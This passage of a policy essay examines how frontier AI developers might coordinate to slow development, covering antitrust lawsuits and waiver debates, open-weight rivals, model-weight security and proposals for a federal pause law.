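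American law generally allows developers to read one another's public texts and act alike without agreeing on anything, so a focal point might avoid this difficulty. But just over a week after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

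The suit may well fail, since two executives who both favour slowing down have not necessarily agreed to do it. Conditional offers carry more legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had explained on a public call with analysts how the company would end a price war if its only rival went along. A developer that says it will pause if its rivals do is making a similar offer, though for a very different reason.

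### Whether companies need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to consider waivers that would let American developers coordinate and set safety standards, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as a narrow waiver for safety measures, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

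FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to meet the rules Anthropic wants. The developers' ownership adds to the suspicion. Microsoft sells its own AI products and, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, holds about 27% of OpenAI, so it could profit if the two companies competed less.

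Several current and former officials say the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to discuss specific concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies they could usually share technical information about cyberattacks.

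That reassurance covers much useful work, such as warning a rival about a new jailbreak or comparing test methods. But the 2014 statement concerns technical information, and Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on how fast they develop AI or when they release it. The officials are probably right about most safety cooperation, though Amodei is probably right about a joint slowdown.

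The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the antitrust experts the business lobby consulted in November mostly opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, but aicentral found no new guidelines after the comment period closed in May.

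Guidance would tell developers when federal agencies were unlikely to sue, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages. Existing statutes on joint research offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and thinks several existing routes leave developers more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

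### Developers that promise nothing

If some developers hold back, others can use the time to catch up. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic also released two new models in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

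According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leaders. If American companies withhold a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model with the same ability could be available between July and the following January. Alaga and Schuett note that developers cannot restrict access to a model once they have released it openly, so a pause after that point could not withdraw it.

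A new entrant can also change what the existing developers do. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile only if every rival adds it, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of doing so. With two rivals, the chance that both add it is 81%, above the 75% threshold in the two-developer example. If a third rival enters, the chance that all three add it drops to 73%, and a careful developer would do better to skip it.

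A column in The New Indian Express describes an academic model of a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The laggard in the model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The column criticises Amodei for writing a lot about restricting China's chips and very little about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. Both measures could matter in practice, since a country with fewer chips would take longer to catch up even if it never became more cautious.

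Some safeguards are useful even if a rival ignores them. A filter that stops Claude from helping to make a biological weapon reduces the danger until an unfiltered model can give the same help. Six to 12 months may be enough for a vaccine maker or a software company to prepare for a specific threat, but Amodei has a longer delay in mind. He told readers in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and American developers could not wait that long without losing their lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

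### Protection that companies cannot buy

A state can use its intelligence agencies to protect its secrets, but a company that promises to protect its model weights may have to defend them against foreign intelligence agencies. For its most dangerous category of model, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly security level SL4. RAND, a research organisation, designed SL4 to stop most routine operations by the world's leading state hackers.

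Companies can improve their security a lot by themselves. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, although it had apparently left much undone until then. To defend against the strongest attackers, a developer would need help that only a government can give, such as secret intelligence about planned attacks, thorough checks on staff, and the threat of retaliation.

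An agreement between governments could also reduce how much security developers need. Anthropic recommends basing the security standard on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. If China joined such a regime, American developers could in theory worry less about Chinese spies. But they would be unwise to relax straight away, because governments often spy on their treaty partners.

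### Why companies may be easier to hold

In some ways, though, companies are easier to hold to commitments than states. A government that breaks a human rights treaty rarely loses citizens to a country that complies, but a developer's most valuable staff can easily move to a competitor. Amodei asks each recruit who joins Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. The claim is hard to check, and it comes from the employer who benefits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

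Amodei admits that rivals are more likely to copy Anthropic's practices when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's attempt to lead by example may therefore encourage rivals to race as well as to be careful.

Staff can also resign and explain why. Joe Benton left an Anthropic safety team in September and wrote that he wanted "to hold AI companies accountable". But he described colleagues who feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. A resignation puts pressure on one company but does not free the others from having to compete.

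Having few members is a more solid advantage. If a safeguard needs everyone to take part, each of the Accord's six signatories must believe that each of the other five is about 94% likely to add it to be 75% confident that all five will. In an agreement between 150 countries, the figure would be 99.8%. Few treaties need every member to comply, but six companies can watch one another more closely than 150 governments can.

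Companies also have a harder time avoiding courts than states do. A state can usually refuse to appear before an international court whose authority it has not accepted, but OpenAI, for example, cannot refuse to answer California's attorney general.

### What a law would change

Some of these limits make coordination weaker, while others rule out particular kinds of it.

| Limit | Effect on coordination | What a government could do |
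|---|---|---|
| A company can amend its own text | Rivals can rely on a promise only for as long as the notice period | Require earlier notice |
| Owners and teams change | A promise may lapse after a sale or a departure | Attach conditions to a sale |
| The government opposes a promise | Companies struggle to keep limits that a powerful buyer rejects | Accept the limits in its own contracts |
| Antitrust law | A formal joint pause is very risky, though most sharing of safety information is not | Make the pause a legal duty |
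| Some developers promise nothing | Safeguards buy months, and a pause of several years fails | Bind every domestic developer and negotiate abroad |
| State hackers want the weights | Companies cannot keep the strictest security promises alone | Provide intelligence and protection |

Anthropic's example gives a rough idea of how much further companies might go if the law also bound their rivals. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop future ones, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

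Such a law seems unlikely to pass soon. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House may not welcome it.

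A law would also give great power to whoever enforced it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon dispute supports this concern, because the government that would decide which models are too dangerous to train has already penalised a developer for limits the government disliked. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, so California could still act if a federal agency became too lenient, though it could do little about one that was too harsh.
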